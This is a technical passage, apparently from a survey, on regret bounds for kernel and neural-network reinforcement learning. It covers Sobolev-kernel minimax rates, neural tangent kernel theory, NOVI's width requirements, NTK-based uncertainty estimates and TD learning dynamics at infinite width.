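Two candidates for the optimal exponent remained, (ν+D)/(2ν+D) from kernel bandits and (ν+2D)/(2ν+2D) from CINDERELLA. In October 2026, Hu and Simchi-Levi proved that neither is right. They consider Sobolev kernels, a class that includes the Matérn kernels, with D_S state dimensions and D_A action dimensions. The smallest possible regret grows, up to logarithms, as K raised to the larger of

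e_A = (ν + D_A)/(2ν + D_A)

e_B = (ν + D_A + 3D_S/2)/(2ν + D_A + 2D_S)

The benchmark from bandits is too pessimistic because an agent in an MDP chooses only its actions. From the second step on, no policy can concentrate on a small region of states, because the densities are bounded. An error that affects only such a region therefore causes little loss of reward.

Both exponents come from environments with hidden bumps of height ε and width w. Each bump marks a small region of actions that is better by ε in the states it covers. The norm of n separate bumps is of order ε·√n·w^(−ν) and must stay bounded, so at a given width, having more bumps requires making each one lower. There are w^(−D_A) regions of actions to search, so a learner that visits a group of states N times can find the bump there only once N·ε²·w^(D_A) reaches about 1.

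Suppose first that every episode begins in the same state and one bump is hidden among that state's actions. Then n = 1 and N = K, so ε = w^ν and w = K^(−1/(2ν+D_A)). The learner loses about ε per episode, for a total of about Kε = K^(e_A). This is the kernel bandit problem on the action space alone.

Now suppose the agent visits all states evenly, and each of the w^(−D_S) groups of states has its own bump. Each group receives only K·w^(D_S) visits, which makes the search harder. But the norm bound applies to all the bumps together, which reduces ε to w^(ν+D_S/2), the same effect as adding D_S/2 to the smoothness ν. The same calculation then gives K^(e_B). Hu and Simchi-Levi show that environments between these two extremes are no harder, and that e_A is the larger exponent exactly when D_A exceeds 2ν.

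### An algorithm that reaches it

Sobolev Optimal Value Iteration (SOVI) adds no bonus to its estimates in later steps. It keeps all Q-functions in a fixed RKHS ball that are consistent with the data so far. It picks a first action and one of these Q-functions that together give a high predicted total reward, then follows that function's greedy policy from the second step on. Because the ball is fixed and the functions contain no bonus, their complexity does not grow with K, and the circular condition on β does not arise.

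SOVI also divides the space into cells and fits polynomials in each, but its analysis uses the shared norm. With ν = 1/2, D_S = 4, D_A = 1 and K = 10^10, the algorithm divides each dimension into about K^(1/10) = 10 intervals, ignoring constants, giving 10^5 cells. Estimating the coefficients adds about √(10^5 · 10^10) to the total regret, or 0.003 per episode. The polynomial error in a single cell can be as large as 10^(−1/2), or 0.3. But a function of bounded norm can be that rough in only a few cells, so the error averaged over states is at most about 10^(−5/2), which is also 0.003.

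SOVI needs an extra test to benefit from this average. Different candidate functions can have their errors in different cells, so checking each cell separately would leave an error of 0.3 everywhere. SOVI therefore also checks the candidates against random combinations of the errors across all cells, drawn from a Gaussian distribution that the kernel determines. If a candidate's error is systematic across many cells, it shows up in some of these combinations, and SOVI discards the candidate.

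The first step needs separate treatment because an adversary may choose the starting states and repeat one forever. SOVI uses coarse cells for starting states it has rarely seen and finer cells as visits accumulate. It also sometimes chooses actions at random to explore.

### What the exponents mean in episodes

The case ν = 1/2 matters for neural networks because Vakili and Olkhovskaya give the same rate of eigenvalue decay for the neural tangent kernel, the kernel of very wide networks, with ReLU activations. The table uses the dimensions from the example above, D_S = 4 and D_A = 1, and ignores constants, logarithms and the horizon. An exponent of e means an average loss per episode of K^(e−1).

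| Rate | Exponent of K | Episodes for an average loss of 0.1 | Extra data needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear MDP with fixed d | 0.5 | 100 | 4 times |
| Minimax rate, Hu and Simchi-Levi | 0.75 | 10,000 | 16 times |
| Kernel bandit benchmark | 0.917 | 10^12 | 4,096 times |
| CINDERELLA, Maran and colleagues | 0.955 | 10^22 | about 4 million times |
| KOVI, as later papers credit it | 1.33 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

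The new exponent changes the table greatly, but the theorem's constants are also very large. For this example with H = 2, the bound contains the factors 7^9.5, about 10^8, and at least 6³, as well as the fifth power of a logarithm. Even if the remaining unspecified constant is 1, the bound falls below the maximum possible regret only after more than 10^86 episodes. The bound also grows with the cube of the norm bound B, and for the robot with six numbers that cube is at least 10^18.

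The rate depends mostly on the number of action dimensions, D_A. If D_A is at most 2ν, the exponent never exceeds 3/4, regardless of the number of state dimensions. If D_A is larger, the exponent is e_A, which doesn't depend on the number of state dimensions. For the simulated dog robot, with 38 action dimensions and 223 state dimensions, ν = 1/2 gives an exponent of 0.987, and reducing the average loss to 0.1 takes about 10^78 episodes. With ν = 5/2 it still takes about 10^17. The robot's deterministic physics violates the assumption in any case.

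Computation is a separate obstacle, because SOVI has to test every function in an infinite set. Hu and Simchi-Levi leave finding an efficient algorithm with the optimal rate as an open problem. PROSTO, an algorithm by Pavlovic and colleagues, runs in polynomial time and has sublinear regret for every Matérn kernel. It keeps the covering number under control by letting the ridge penalty grow as a power of K and using a coarser grid. The learner never sees rewards, only a noisy answer to which of two episodes was better. A learner that sees rewards could generate such answers itself, so the guarantee also applies to ordinary feedback if the reward function is the same at every step. In the five-dimensional example, though, PROSTO's regret exponent is 0.992, and reaching an average loss of 0.1 takes about 10^132 episodes.

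## When does a neural network behave like a linear model?

A neural network is almost linear in its weights near their starting values, and its gradients there act as features. If training never moves the weights far, fitting the network amounts to regression on these features, and the kernel formulas of the last section apply. This happens in very wide networks if the output has the right scale.

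### Gradients as features

Yang and colleagues represent each Q-function by a network with one hidden layer of 2m neurons:

f(z;W) = (1/√(2m)) Σⱼ bⱼ·act(Wⱼ·z)

The input z is a unit vector. To get one from a state-action pair with D coordinates without losing information, we can append a constant coordinate and rescale, so that z has D+1 coordinates. Wⱼ is the weight vector of neuron j, bⱼ is +1 or −1, and act is the activation function, for example the ReLU, act(u) = max(u, 0). The first m neurons start with random signs and random Gaussian weight vectors of length about 1. The other m neurons start as copies with the opposite signs, so the two halves cancel and the initial output is zero everywhere. Training changes only W.

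For weights W close to the starting weights W₀, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

f(z;W) ≈ f(z;W₀) + φ(z)·(W − W₀)

where φ(z) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, evaluated at W₀. The right-hand side is linear in the weight change, although it is usually not linear in z. The part of φ(z) that belongs to neuron j is

bⱼ·act′(Wⱼ·z)·z/√(2m)

With the ReLU, act′ is 1 if the neuron is active on z and 0 otherwise, so each part of the feature vector is either a scaled copy of z or zero.

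The inner product of the features at two inputs is z·z′ times an average over the neurons of act′(Wⱼ·z)·act′(Wⱼ·z′). As m grows, this random average settles at its expected value, which gives the kernel

k(z,z′) = (z·z′)·E[act′(w·z)·act′(w·z′)]

for a random Gaussian vector w. This is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced for networks of any depth in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018).

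### The ReLU kernel

For the ReLU, the expectation is the share of random neurons that are active on both inputs. *Benign Overfitting for Regression with Trained Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2024) computes it by looking only at the plane that contains z and z′. In that plane, w points in a uniformly random direction. The directions that activate the neuron on z form a half-circle, and so do the directions that activate it on z′. If the angle between the inputs is θ, the two half-circles overlap in an arc of π − θ out of 2π. Therefore

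k(z,z′) = cos θ · (π − θ)/(2π)

| Angle between inputs | cos θ | Share of neurons active on both | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1/2 | 0.500 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.167 |
| 120° | −0.5 | 1/6 | −0.083 |

When two inputs are at 90° to each other, the kernel is zero, so to first order, training on one does not change the output at the other. A finite network has a slightly different kernel because its neurons are a random sample. At 60°, the typical deviation is about 0.024 for m = 100 neurons and 0.0024 for m = 10,000.

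If training also changes the signs bⱼ as ordinary weights, the kernel gains a second term. *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels* (Bietti and Mairal, 2019) shows that this term matters little for rapidly varying functions, which depend almost entirely on the first layer.

### Why width keeps the weights close to the start

Suppose training has to raise the output at one input z from 0 to 1. About m neurons are active on z. If each of them moves its weight vector a distance δ in the direction that raises the output fastest, the output rises by m·δ/√(2m), so δ must be √(2/m). That is 0.14 for m = 100 and 0.014 for m = 10,000, while each weight vector starts with a length of about 1. The weights as a whole move a distance of √2 at any width, but in a wider network this movement is spread over more neurons.

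The error of the linear approximation shrinks with δ. For a smooth activation, each neuron has a second-order error of order δ², or 1/m. Adding up 2m such errors and multiplying by 1/√(2m) gives a total of order 1/√m. For the ReLU, the approximation is exact for every neuron that does not switch on or off at z during training. Only neurons with Wⱼ·z within δ of zero can switch, and they make up a fraction of order 1/√m of all neurons. Each contributes an error of order δ, so after the same scaling the total is again of order 1/√m.

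The weights have to move further to fit more data, especially if the targets are noisy. Vakili, Bromberg and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Neural Networks*, bound the error of the linear approximation by the square of the total distance the weights move, times a factor that shrinks as the network gets wider. A network wide enough for a hundred observations may therefore be too narrow for a million.

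In the infinite-width limit, the kernel at initialization equals the NTK and stays fixed during training. Jacot and co-authors proved this for any bounded training time. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) found in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that the predictions of practical-size networks also agreed closely with those of their linearizations, across several architectures and loss functions. Their experiments used fixed targets, whereas the targets in value learning change during training.

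### Training as kernel regression

Let the network fit targets y₁, …, yₙ at inputs z₁, …, zₙ by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on half the sum of squared errors. The weights move along Σᵢ φ(zᵢ)(yᵢ − f(zᵢ)). Taking the inner product with φ(z) gives the change in the output at any input z:

df(z)/dt = −Σᵢ k(z,zᵢ)(f(zᵢ) − yᵢ)

Each error thus changes the output everywhere, in proportion to the kernel. Let G and g(z) be the kernel matrix and the list of kernel values from the last section. Because G does not change during training and the initial output is zero, the equation has an exact solution:

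f(z) at time t = g(z)ᵀG⁻¹(I − e^(−Gt))y

For two training inputs 60° apart, with targets 1 and 0, the diagonal entries of G are 1/2 and the off-diagonal entries are 1/6. The eigenvalue is 2/3 for the average of the two outputs and 1/3 for their difference, so the network learns the average twice as fast. The output at the second input starts at its correct value of 0, rises to 1/8 at about t = 2.1, and then falls back toward 0 as the network learns the difference between the two outputs.

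As t goes to infinity, the solution becomes g(z)ᵀG⁻¹y, which is kernel regression without a ridge penalty. Stopping early acts much like adding that penalty. In a direction where G has eigenvalue s, gradient flow has fitted a fraction 1 − e^(−st) of the target by time t, while ridge regression fits s/(s+λ), so λ corresponds roughly to 1/t. Yang and colleagues obtain the ridge formula directly by adding λ‖W − W₀‖² to the sum of squared errors, which penalizes distance from the starting weights.

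Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Eigenvalue Decay Rates of a Class of Neural-Network Related Kernel*, prove that wide ReLU networks of any depth approach the kernel predictor uniformly over all inputs. Earlier proofs often covered only one input at a time. They also show that stopping training early matters, because a network trained until it fits noisy data perfectly does not generalize well.

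In value learning, the data and the targets change during training. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2026) shows that in the infinite-width limit the kernel stays constant even when the training data change at intervals. If the targets are also frozen between changes, training in each interval is a regression of the kind above, starting from the function the previous interval produced. The order of the data still affects the final function.

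### Lazy training

Whether a wide network behaves like a linear model also depends on how its output is scaled. Changing the factor from 1/√(2m) to 1/(2m) makes the output a plain average over neurons. Each of the m active neurons then has to move by 2 to raise the output by 1, however wide the network is, and 2 is more than a neuron's starting length. The gradients and the kernel therefore change during training. Theorists call this scaling the mean-field regime.

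Chizat, Oyallon and Bach explained the difference in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018). They use the term "lazy training" for any model that behaves like its linearization at the start of training. Their argument applies to nearly all models with adjustable parameters, not just neural networks. If a model's output is multiplied by a large number α, the weights need to move only about 1/α as far to change the scaled output by 1. The second-order error is then of order α·(1/α)², or 1/α, so the model becomes more linear as α grows. The 1/√(2m) scaling is the plain average multiplied by α = √(2m), so networks with this scaling become lazy as they get wider.

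The argument requires an initial output close to zero. Otherwise, multiplying by α also enlarges the initial output, and the distance the weights must move to cancel it does not shrink as α grows. The symmetric initialization that Yang and colleagues use makes the initial output exactly zero.

### Which functions the kernel learns easily

On a sphere, the eigenfunctions of the NTK are the spherical harmonics, the counterparts of sines and cosines on a circle. Geifman, Yadav and colleagues (2020), in *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels*, note that gradient descent needs about 1/σ steps to learn an eigenfunction with eigenvalue σ. For the ReLU kernel and inputs with D+1 coordinates, the eigenvalue at frequency κ is of order κ^(−(D+1)), so when D = 5, doubling the frequency makes learning take about 2⁶ = 64 times as long. *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias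 of Deep Learning* (2019) proves that two-layer ReLU networks learn low-frequency components first because those components have larger eigenvalues.

To compare this with the kernels of the last section, we need the eigenvalues in decreasing order, counting repeats. There are about κ^(D−1) harmonics of frequency κ, so about κ^D with frequency up to κ. The j-th eigenvalue thus belongs to a frequency of about j^(1/D), and its size is of order

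j^(−(D+1)/D)

Li and colleagues show that this rate also holds on general regions of D-dimensional space for a wide class of input distributions. Their result covers fully connected ReLU networks with a bias, a trainable constant added to each neuron's input. The exponent is 1.2 for D = 5 and 1.004 for the simulated dog robot, which has D = 261. For the robot, the bound on information gain grows almost in proportion to K.

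Smoother activations make the eigenvalues fall faster. For the activation max(u, 0)^s, Vakili and colleagues find the exponent (D+2s−1)/D, which is 1.6 for s = 2 and D = 5. *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes* (Bietti and Bach, 2020) shows that if the activation is infinitely smooth, the eigenvalues fall faster than any power of j. Faster decay reduces the information gain, but the RKHS also contains fewer functions, so the assumption that every Bellman backup lies in it is harder to satisfy.

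The two-layer ReLU kernel also has a blind spot. With u = cos θ, its formula can be rewritten as

k = u/4 + u·arcsin(u)/(2π)

The first term is linear in z, and the second is even, meaning that it has the same value at z and −z. Every function in the RKHS is therefore the sum of a linear function and an even function. Bietti and Mairal showed that all odd frequencies from 3 upwards are missing. A network that receives both z and −z cannot learn these frequencies in the lazy regime, at any width. Adding a bias or a third layer solves the problem. Appending a constant coordinate to the input avoids it, because −z is then never an input.

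### The link to the Laplace kernel

Much of the NTK literature calls the exponential kernel of the last section (Matérn with ν = 1/2) the "Laplace kernel". When two inputs are close, it falls in proportion to the distance between them. So does the ReLU NTK, which is about 1/2 − θ/(2π) for a small angle θ. A Gaussian kernel falls with the square of the distance. Bietti and Bach prove that on a sphere, a kernel's behaviour near θ = 0 and θ = 180° determines how fast its eigenvalues fall. The Laplace kernel and the ReLU NTK both have a sharp peak at θ = 0, so their eigenvalues fall at the same rate.

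Geifman and colleagues proved that the NTK and the Laplace kernel have the same RKHS if the network has two layers and a bias. *Deep Neural Tangent Kernel and Laplace Kernel Have the Same RKHS* (Chen and Xu, 2020) extended this to fully connected ReLU networks of any depth. For two layers without a bias, Vakili and colleagues showed only that the Laplace kernel's RKHS contains the NTK's, because the NTK lacks the odd frequencies.

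These theorems hold for inputs on the unit sphere. They show that the RKHSs of the two kernels contain the same functions, but their norms agree only up to constant factors, so regression with each kernel on the same data can give somewhat different predictions. The kernels differ more fundamentally away from the sphere. If the network has no bias, doubling the input doubles the value of every function in the NTK's RKHS, whereas the Laplace kernel depends only on the distance between inputs.

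In practice, the NTK and the Laplace kernel perform similarly. Geifman and colleagues compared them on 90 small classification datasets and found an average accuracy of 82.0% for the NTK, 81.7% for a Laplace kernel adjusted to scale with the input as the NTK does, and 81.0% for trained neural networks.

### What a fixed kernel rules out

The random starting weights of a lazy network fix its features before training. Training only adjusts how the network combines them. Bietti and Mairal point out that this does not explain the common observation that the early layers of image networks change during training to detect useful features such as edges.

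For this reason, the kernel guarantees do not cover some very simple networks. A single ReLU neuron computes the target max(w·z, 0) exactly, but the target's slope jumps where w·z = 0. Functions in the RKHS of the ReLU kernel need square-integrable derivatives up to order (D+1)/2, and a function with such a jump in slope has them only up to orders below 3/2. If the jump lies inside the input domain and D is at least 2, the target therefore has infinite RKHS norm. A wide lazy network can still approximate it, but the kernel guarantees assume a bounded norm. *An L^2 Analysis of Reinforcement Learning in High Dimensions* (Long, Han and E, 2021) instead uses the Barron space, a much larger class of functions that suits networks whose neurons can change during training. In that space, the target has norm at most 1 if w is a unit vector.

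A fixed kernel also fails to capture the benefits of depth. Bietti and Bach proved that adding layers to a fully connected ReLU network doesn't change how fast the eigenvalues of its NTK decay. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, kernel regression with the NTK reached 98.49% accuracy with two layers and 98.46% with five.

The gap between the NTK and a trained network depends on the task. Geifman and colleagues also report results on a particle-physics dataset of 11 million examples, using a score where 100 is perfect. The NTK scored 82.1 and the Laplace kernel 82.0, slightly above a shallow trained network at 81.6, but a deep trained network scored 88.5. On a second physics dataset, the NTK scored 87.7 and the deep network 87.9.

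## Do the exploration guarantees carry over to neural networks?

A very wide network behaves like kernel regression with the neural tangent kernel (NTK), and the optimistic kernel method KOVI explores efficiently when the kernel's eigenvalues fall fast enough. In the paper that introduced KOVI, Yang and colleagues combined these results to prove an exploration guarantee for neural networks. But the guarantee requires networks far wider than anyone could build and doesn't cover the ReLU, one of the most common activations.

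### Optimism with a network

Yang and colleagues call their algorithm NOVI, for neural optimistic least-squares value iteration. It replaces the linear function in LSVI-UCB with the two-layer network f(z;W) from the last section, which has 2m neurons and an initial output of zero. Before each episode, the learner works backwards from the last step. At each step it looks for the weights Ŵ that minimize

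Σᵢ [yᵢ − f(zᵢ;W)]² + λ‖W − W₀‖²

where zᵢ is the state-action pair from episode i, yᵢ is the reward plus the estimated value of the next state, and W₀ is the vector of starting weights.

Unlike ridge regression, fitting the neural network has no exact formula for the minimum. Yang and colleagues assume an oracle that returns the global minimum, citing proofs that gradient descent finds it when the network is wide enough. The algorithm calls this oracle 10,000 times in a run of 1,000 episodes with ten steps each.

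The bonus is β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), as in LSVI-UCB, but the feature vector φ is now the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights, evaluated at Ŵ. The matrix Λ is λI plus the sum of φᵢφᵢᵀ over the recorded pairs, where φᵢ is computed with the weights the learner fitted just after episode i. The features therefore change a little each time the learner refits the network.

Λ has one row and one column for every weight. A network with 1,000 neurons and six input coordinates has 6,000 weights, so Λ has 36 million entries, which is manageable. With a million weights, Λ has 10^12 entries and takes four terabytes in single precision. The kernel form of the bonus avoids this matrix, but the learner must then store a full gradient for every recorded pair.

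The guarantee also needs a closure assumption like KOVI's. The Bellman backup of every function with values between 0 and H must have the form

E[act′(w·z) · (z·α(w))]

where w is a random starting weight vector and α(w) is a vector of length at most RH/√(D+1) for some constant R. To first order, an infinitely wide network computes this function after each neuron has moved by α(w)/√(2m), up to sign. So a network must be able to reach every backup without moving any neuron far. These functions form a dense subset of the NTK's RKHS. They are continuous, so the assumption excludes deterministic transitions for the same reason as in the kernel case.

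### The network as a slightly wrong kernel method

The proof relies on the fitted weights staying near their starting values. At W₀ the network's output is zero, so the loss there is the sum of the squared targets, which is at most KH². The minimum cannot be higher than that, and the penalty is part of it, so

‖Ŵ − W₀‖ ≤ H√(K/λ)

This limit does not depend on the width, so the output and gradients of a wider network stay closer to those of its linearization at W₀.

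The proof can therefore replace the shifting features with the fixed gradients at W₀, at the cost of an error ι, and then follow the argument for KOVI. Yang and colleagues show that the learner's estimate is never more than 5βι below the true backup. It is therefore optimistic up to that error. It is also never above the true backup by more than 5βι plus two bonuses. Summing over all steps gives

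Regret(K) ≤ 5βH√(KΓ) + 10βKH·ι, with ι = K^(7/12) · H^(1/6) · m^(−1/12) · (log m)^(1/4)

The first term is KOVI's bound, where Γ is now the information gain of the finite network's kernel. The second has the same form as the term added to LSVI-UCB's regret bound when an MDP is only approximately linear, with ι as the size of the error. Because ι grows with K, this term grows at least as fast as K^(19/12) at a fixed width, so the network has to get wider as the run gets longer.

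The LSVI-UCB bound would be useless if applied directly to a finite network, with the gradient for each weight as one feature, because such a network has far more weights than the learner has episodes.

### How wide the network must be

The theorem requires m to be at least of order

β¹² · K¹³ · H¹⁴ · (log m)³

At exactly this width, the second term equals 10√K, which is smaller than the first term. The error ι shrinks only as m^(−1/12), so halving it takes about 4,096 times as many neurons.

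The theorem requires (β/H)² to be at least 32·log(2KH), plus terms for the information gain and the covering number. For a tiny experiment with K = 1,000 and H = 10, β must therefore be at least 178. Ignoring constants and the logarithm, m must then be at least 10^80, which is about the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Even a network of that size would have no useful guarantee after 1,000 episodes, because the first term of the bound would be at least 280,000·√Γ and the regret cannot exceed 10,000. If Γ were only 1, the bound would become informative after about 1.4 million episodes, but m would then have to be about 10^122.

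The width condition is probably far from tight. If the activation's second derivative is at most 1 and λ = 1, then by Taylor's theorem the network's output differs from its linearization by at most ‖W − W₀‖²/(2√(2m)) at any input, which is of order KH²/√m. This error falls much faster than m^(−1/12). Still, keeping it below 1/√K in the same experiment would take about K³H⁴, or 10^13, neurons by this estimate.

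### Which activations the theorem covers

Yang and colleagues assume that the activation's derivative is Lipschitz, meaning that its rate of change is bounded. The ReLU's derivative jumps from 0 to 1, so their theorem does not cover ReLU networks.

Removing this condition would not help, because the eigenvalues of the ReLU's NTK fall too slowly. The first term of the regret bound is at least of order Γ√K. If the eigenvalues fall as j^(−p), the best known bound on Γ is of order K^(1/p), so the regret bound is sublinear only if p > 2. For the ReLU, p is 1 + 1/D, which is at most 2. Yang and colleagues use a looser bound on Γ, and Vakili and Olkhovskaya calculate that Yang and colleagues' result needs p to be greater than the number of input coordinates plus 2. With D = 5 and an appended constant coordinate, there are six input coordinates, so p must be greater than 8, while the ReLU has p =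 1.2.

Yang and colleagues verify the spectrum for three kinds of activation. The table gives the results for D = 5, with the ReLU for comparison.

| Activation | Eigenvalues of the NTK | Regret bound for very wide networks |
|---|---|---|
| u² | 21 nonzero | √K, up to logarithms |
| sin(u + random offset) | exponential decay | √K times about the tenth power of log K |
| max(u, 0)^(s+1), s = 1, 2, … | fall as j^(−p), p = 1 + (2s+1)/5 | sublinear only for s of at least 24 |
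| ReLU | fall as j^(−1.2) | none |

The kernel of the quadratic activation is proportional to (z·z′)², so its features are the products of pairs of input coordinates. An input with six coordinates has 21 such products, and the input for the simulated dog robot has 34,453. Under the closure assumption, the environment is a linear MDP in these products, so LSVI-UCB could solve it without a network.

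The sine activation gives a kernel with infinitely many features, (z·z′)·exp(−‖z − z′‖²/2). Its RKHS contains only extremely smooth functions, so the closure assumption is very restrictive.

Powers of the ReLU are closest to the activations used in practice, but they need a very high power to get a sublinear regret bound. For D = 5, putting their eigenvalues into the exponents of Yang and colleagues' corollary gives a sublinear bound only for powers of 25 and above. With the activation max(u, 0)^25, the bound grows as K^0.994, and a neuron outputs 0.07 for an input of 0.9 and about 0.00000003 for an input of 0.5.

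Exploration is still possible with functions from the ReLU NTK's RKHS. On the sphere, this space is the same as the Laplace kernel's. SOVI, by Hu and Simchi-Levi, and PROSTO, by Pavlovic and colleagues, both have sublinear regret for that kernel, though neither trains a network.

### Bandits, reward-free exploration and fixed datasets

Yang and colleagues took the idea for NOVI's bonus from NeuralUCB, a 2019 algorithm by Zhou, Li and Gu for contextual bandits. In a contextual bandit, the agent sees a state, picks one action, receives a reward and starts again, so H = 1. The kernel version of NeuralUCB has a regret bound of Γ√K, the same as KOVI with H = 1. For the ReLU spectrum with D = 5, this bound is K^1.33. Vakili and Olkhovskaya list other kernel bandit algorithms with regret √(ΓK), or K^0.917 in this example, but none of them seems to work when actions also affect the next state.

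According to St-Arnaud and colleagues, Qiu and co-authors (2021) extended reward-free exploration to kernels and neural networks. The number of episodes their algorithm needs to find an ε-optimal policy grows as 1/ε². In KOVI's analysis, the same rate holds only for kernels whose eigenvalues fall rapidly. With slower decay, the number of episodes grows as a higher power of 1/ε.

Much smaller networks are enough if the learner does not have to explore. Long and colleagues assume a simulator and a fixed sampling distribution for each step. The learner draws n state-action pairs per step, queries the simulator for rewards and next states, and fits a two-layer ReLU network for each action, working backwards. They assume that the rewards and the transition densities have bounded norm in the Barron space, so neurons may move far from their starting weights. With A actions and m neurons in each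 network, the policy's shortfall is at most of order

κH³ · [(A/n)^(1/4) + m^(−1/2)]

up to logarithms. The constant κ measures how badly the sampling distributions cover the pairs that some policy could visit. The formula does not contain the number of state dimensions. With four actions and a million samples per step, the two terms in the bracket are equal at 500 neurons per action.

The guarantee is weak in other ways. Halving the error takes 16 times as much data. For H = 10 and four actions, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 1 out of a possible 10 takes about 4 × 10^12 samples per step, even with κ = 1 and constants left out. The guarantee requires a finite number of actions and allows deterministic transitions only if the agent can reach finitely many states. It also requires the learner to find the global minimum of its loss, and the proofs that gradient descent does so apply to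 much wider networks.

The learner uses the simulator only to obtain outcomes for randomly drawn pairs. The same theorem therefore covers offline learning if the recorded pairs at each step are independent draws from a distribution with good coverage.

A bound on the average squared error over the sampling distribution is not enough for optimistic exploration, because an optimistic bonus has to cover the error at every state-action pair, including those the agent has never tried. Long and colleagues point out that limiting the largest error to ε takes on the order of ε^(−d) samples when the state has d dimensions.

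*Finite-Time Convergence and Regret Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) proves a regret bound for deep ReLU networks without assuming access to a simulator. The agent observes its environment only partially, so the network takes the agent's last few actions and observations as input. The algorithm evaluates its current policy by temporal-difference (TD) learning for N^(2/3) steps, then shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimated values. It repeats this N^(1/3) times, for N steps in all. The regret is of order N^(5/6), up to logarithms, so halving the average regret per step takes about 64 times as many steps.

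Each layer must have at least N² neurons and at least N^(p/12), where p is the number of input coordinates. For N = 10,000, that means 10^8 neurons per layer, and therefore 10^16 weights, when p is at most 24. The dog robot's input has 261 coordinates, which would require 10^87 neurons per layer. Huang and colleagues also assume that, at every width, some set of weights within a constant distance of the starting weights approximates the true values well.

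The bound avoids the problem with the ReLU spectrum because the algorithm has no exploration bonus. Instead, Huang and colleagues assume concentrability: the data from every policy during learning must cover what the best policy does. In the combination lock with four actions and forty steps, the initial random policy gets through the first half with a probability of about one in 10^12. The constant in the assumption is then about 10^12, and the regret bound hides it. Their experiment, a maze with 11 states, does not test difficult exploration either. With a memory of two or four steps, their method was more stable than Q-learning and learned faster than an actor-critic method, which trains a separate network for the policy.

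### Uncertainty estimates from the NTK

The NTK has been more useful in practice for designing and explaining uncertainty estimates. A standard way to estimate a network's uncertainty is to train an ensemble, a set of networks with different random starting weights, and measure how much their predictions differ. The predictions are similar near the training data and differ elsewhere, because each network keeps part of its random initial function there.

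For ordinary regression with infinitely wide networks, this disagreement has an exact formula. It contains the NTK, which governs training, and a second kernel, which is the covariance of the random initial functions. If the two kernels were equal, the ensemble's variance at z would be

k(z,z) − g(z)ᵀG⁻¹g(z)

where G and g(z) again hold the kernel values for the training inputs. This is the bracket in KOVI's bonus without the ridge penalty, so the disagreement of an ensemble is closely related to an optimistic bonus. An ensemble needs no matrix with a row for every weight, but training 100 networks costs 100 times as much as training one.

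Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, obtain the same estimate from a single trained network. Their method, UVU, starts from a fixed random network g that is never trained. It defines an artificial reward

g(s,a) − γ·g(s′,a′)

where a′ is the action that the policy under evaluation takes in the next state s′. With this reward, g satisfies the Bellman equation exactly. A second network, u, learns values for the artificial reward by TD learning, and the squared difference between u and g is the uncertainty estimate. If the data cover everything the policy will do, u can recover g and the estimate is zero.

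For example, suppose an agent has recorded only action a along a chain of states, and we evaluate a policy that takes action b in the third state. The data contain no outcome for b, so u and g differ there by some random amount. TD learning passes this difference back to the second state, multiplied by γ, and to the first state, multiplied by γ². With γ = 0.7, the squared difference is 49% as large in the second state and 24% as large in the first. An older method, random network distillation, trains a network to copy a random one directly. Its uncertainty estimate would be almost zero in the first two states, where the agent has tried action a, even though the policy later takes an untried action.

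Zanger and colleagues prove that, in the infinite-width limit, UVU's squared errors are equivalent to the variance of an ensemble of independently trained value functions. Both of UVU's networks also take a description of the policy as an input, so one model can assess many policies. Zanger and colleagues compared an ensemble of 128 networks with a single 128-output UVU model on policies that take the unknown action b with probability 1 − z at each step of the chain. Both methods showed high uncertainty early in the chain, and low uncertainty near its end or when z was close to 1. With z = 0.9, the probability that a policy takes b at least once is 65% with ten steps left and 19% with two steps left.

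They also tested UVU on tasks from MiniGrid, a set of small grid environments. The agent learned several tasks from a fixed dataset and had to reject tasks it could not perform. UVU did about as well as large ensembles and needed much less computation. The test measures whether an agent can recognize the limits of its data, and it does not involve exploration.

St-Arnaud and colleagues used the NTK for exploration. Their method uses an explicit formula for the values that an infinitely wide ReLU network learns. With this formula, a standard optimization solver can search all possible state-action pairs for those where the prediction differs most from its TD target, and the agent then explores there. In a deterministic grid environment, the method learned from substantially fewer samples than standard deep Q-learning. The solver needs explicit constraints describing which states can occur,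 and these are easy to write for a grid but much harder for camera images.

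## Does value learning converge when the network is very wide?

NOVI fits a fresh network at every step of the episode. Deep reinforcement learning usually trains a single network by temporal-difference (TD) learning instead, so the training targets change whenever the network does. In the infinite-width limit, this process becomes a linear differential equation. The solution converges if the training data come from the policy being evaluated. With other data, the value estimates can grow without limit, and widening the network does not prevent this.

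### TD learning with a fixed kernel

Consider the discounted setting, and suppose the learner wants the Q-function of one fixed policy. It has n recorded transitions. Transition i starts at the state-action pair zᵢ, gives reward rᵢ and leads to the pair zᵢ′, made up of the next state and the action the policy takes there. The TD error of the network f on this transition is

δᵢ = f(zᵢ) − rᵢ − γf(zᵢ′)

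TD learning moves the weights along −Σᵢ δᵢφ(zᵢ), where φ is the gradient of the network's output. It ignores the fact that the target rᵢ + γf(zᵢ′) also depends on the weights. If the gradients stay fixed, the value at any pair z changes as

df(z)/dt = −Σᵢ k(z,zᵢ)δᵢ

This has the same form as the equation for regression, except that the targets now contain f itself. Applying it to both ends of every transition gives an equation for the list of TD errors:

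dδ/dt = −(G − γG′)δ

Here G has entries k(zᵢ,zⱼ) and G′ has entries k(zᵢ′,zⱼ). The errors shrink to zero from every starting point exactly when all eigenvalues of G − γG′ have positive real parts. Ordinary regression involves only G, whose eigenvalues are never negative. The matrix G′ measures how much an update at one pair changes the values of the next pairs, and it need not be small compared with G.

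If training converges and the initial output is zero, the network ends at

f(z) = g(z)ᵀ(G − γG′)⁻¹r

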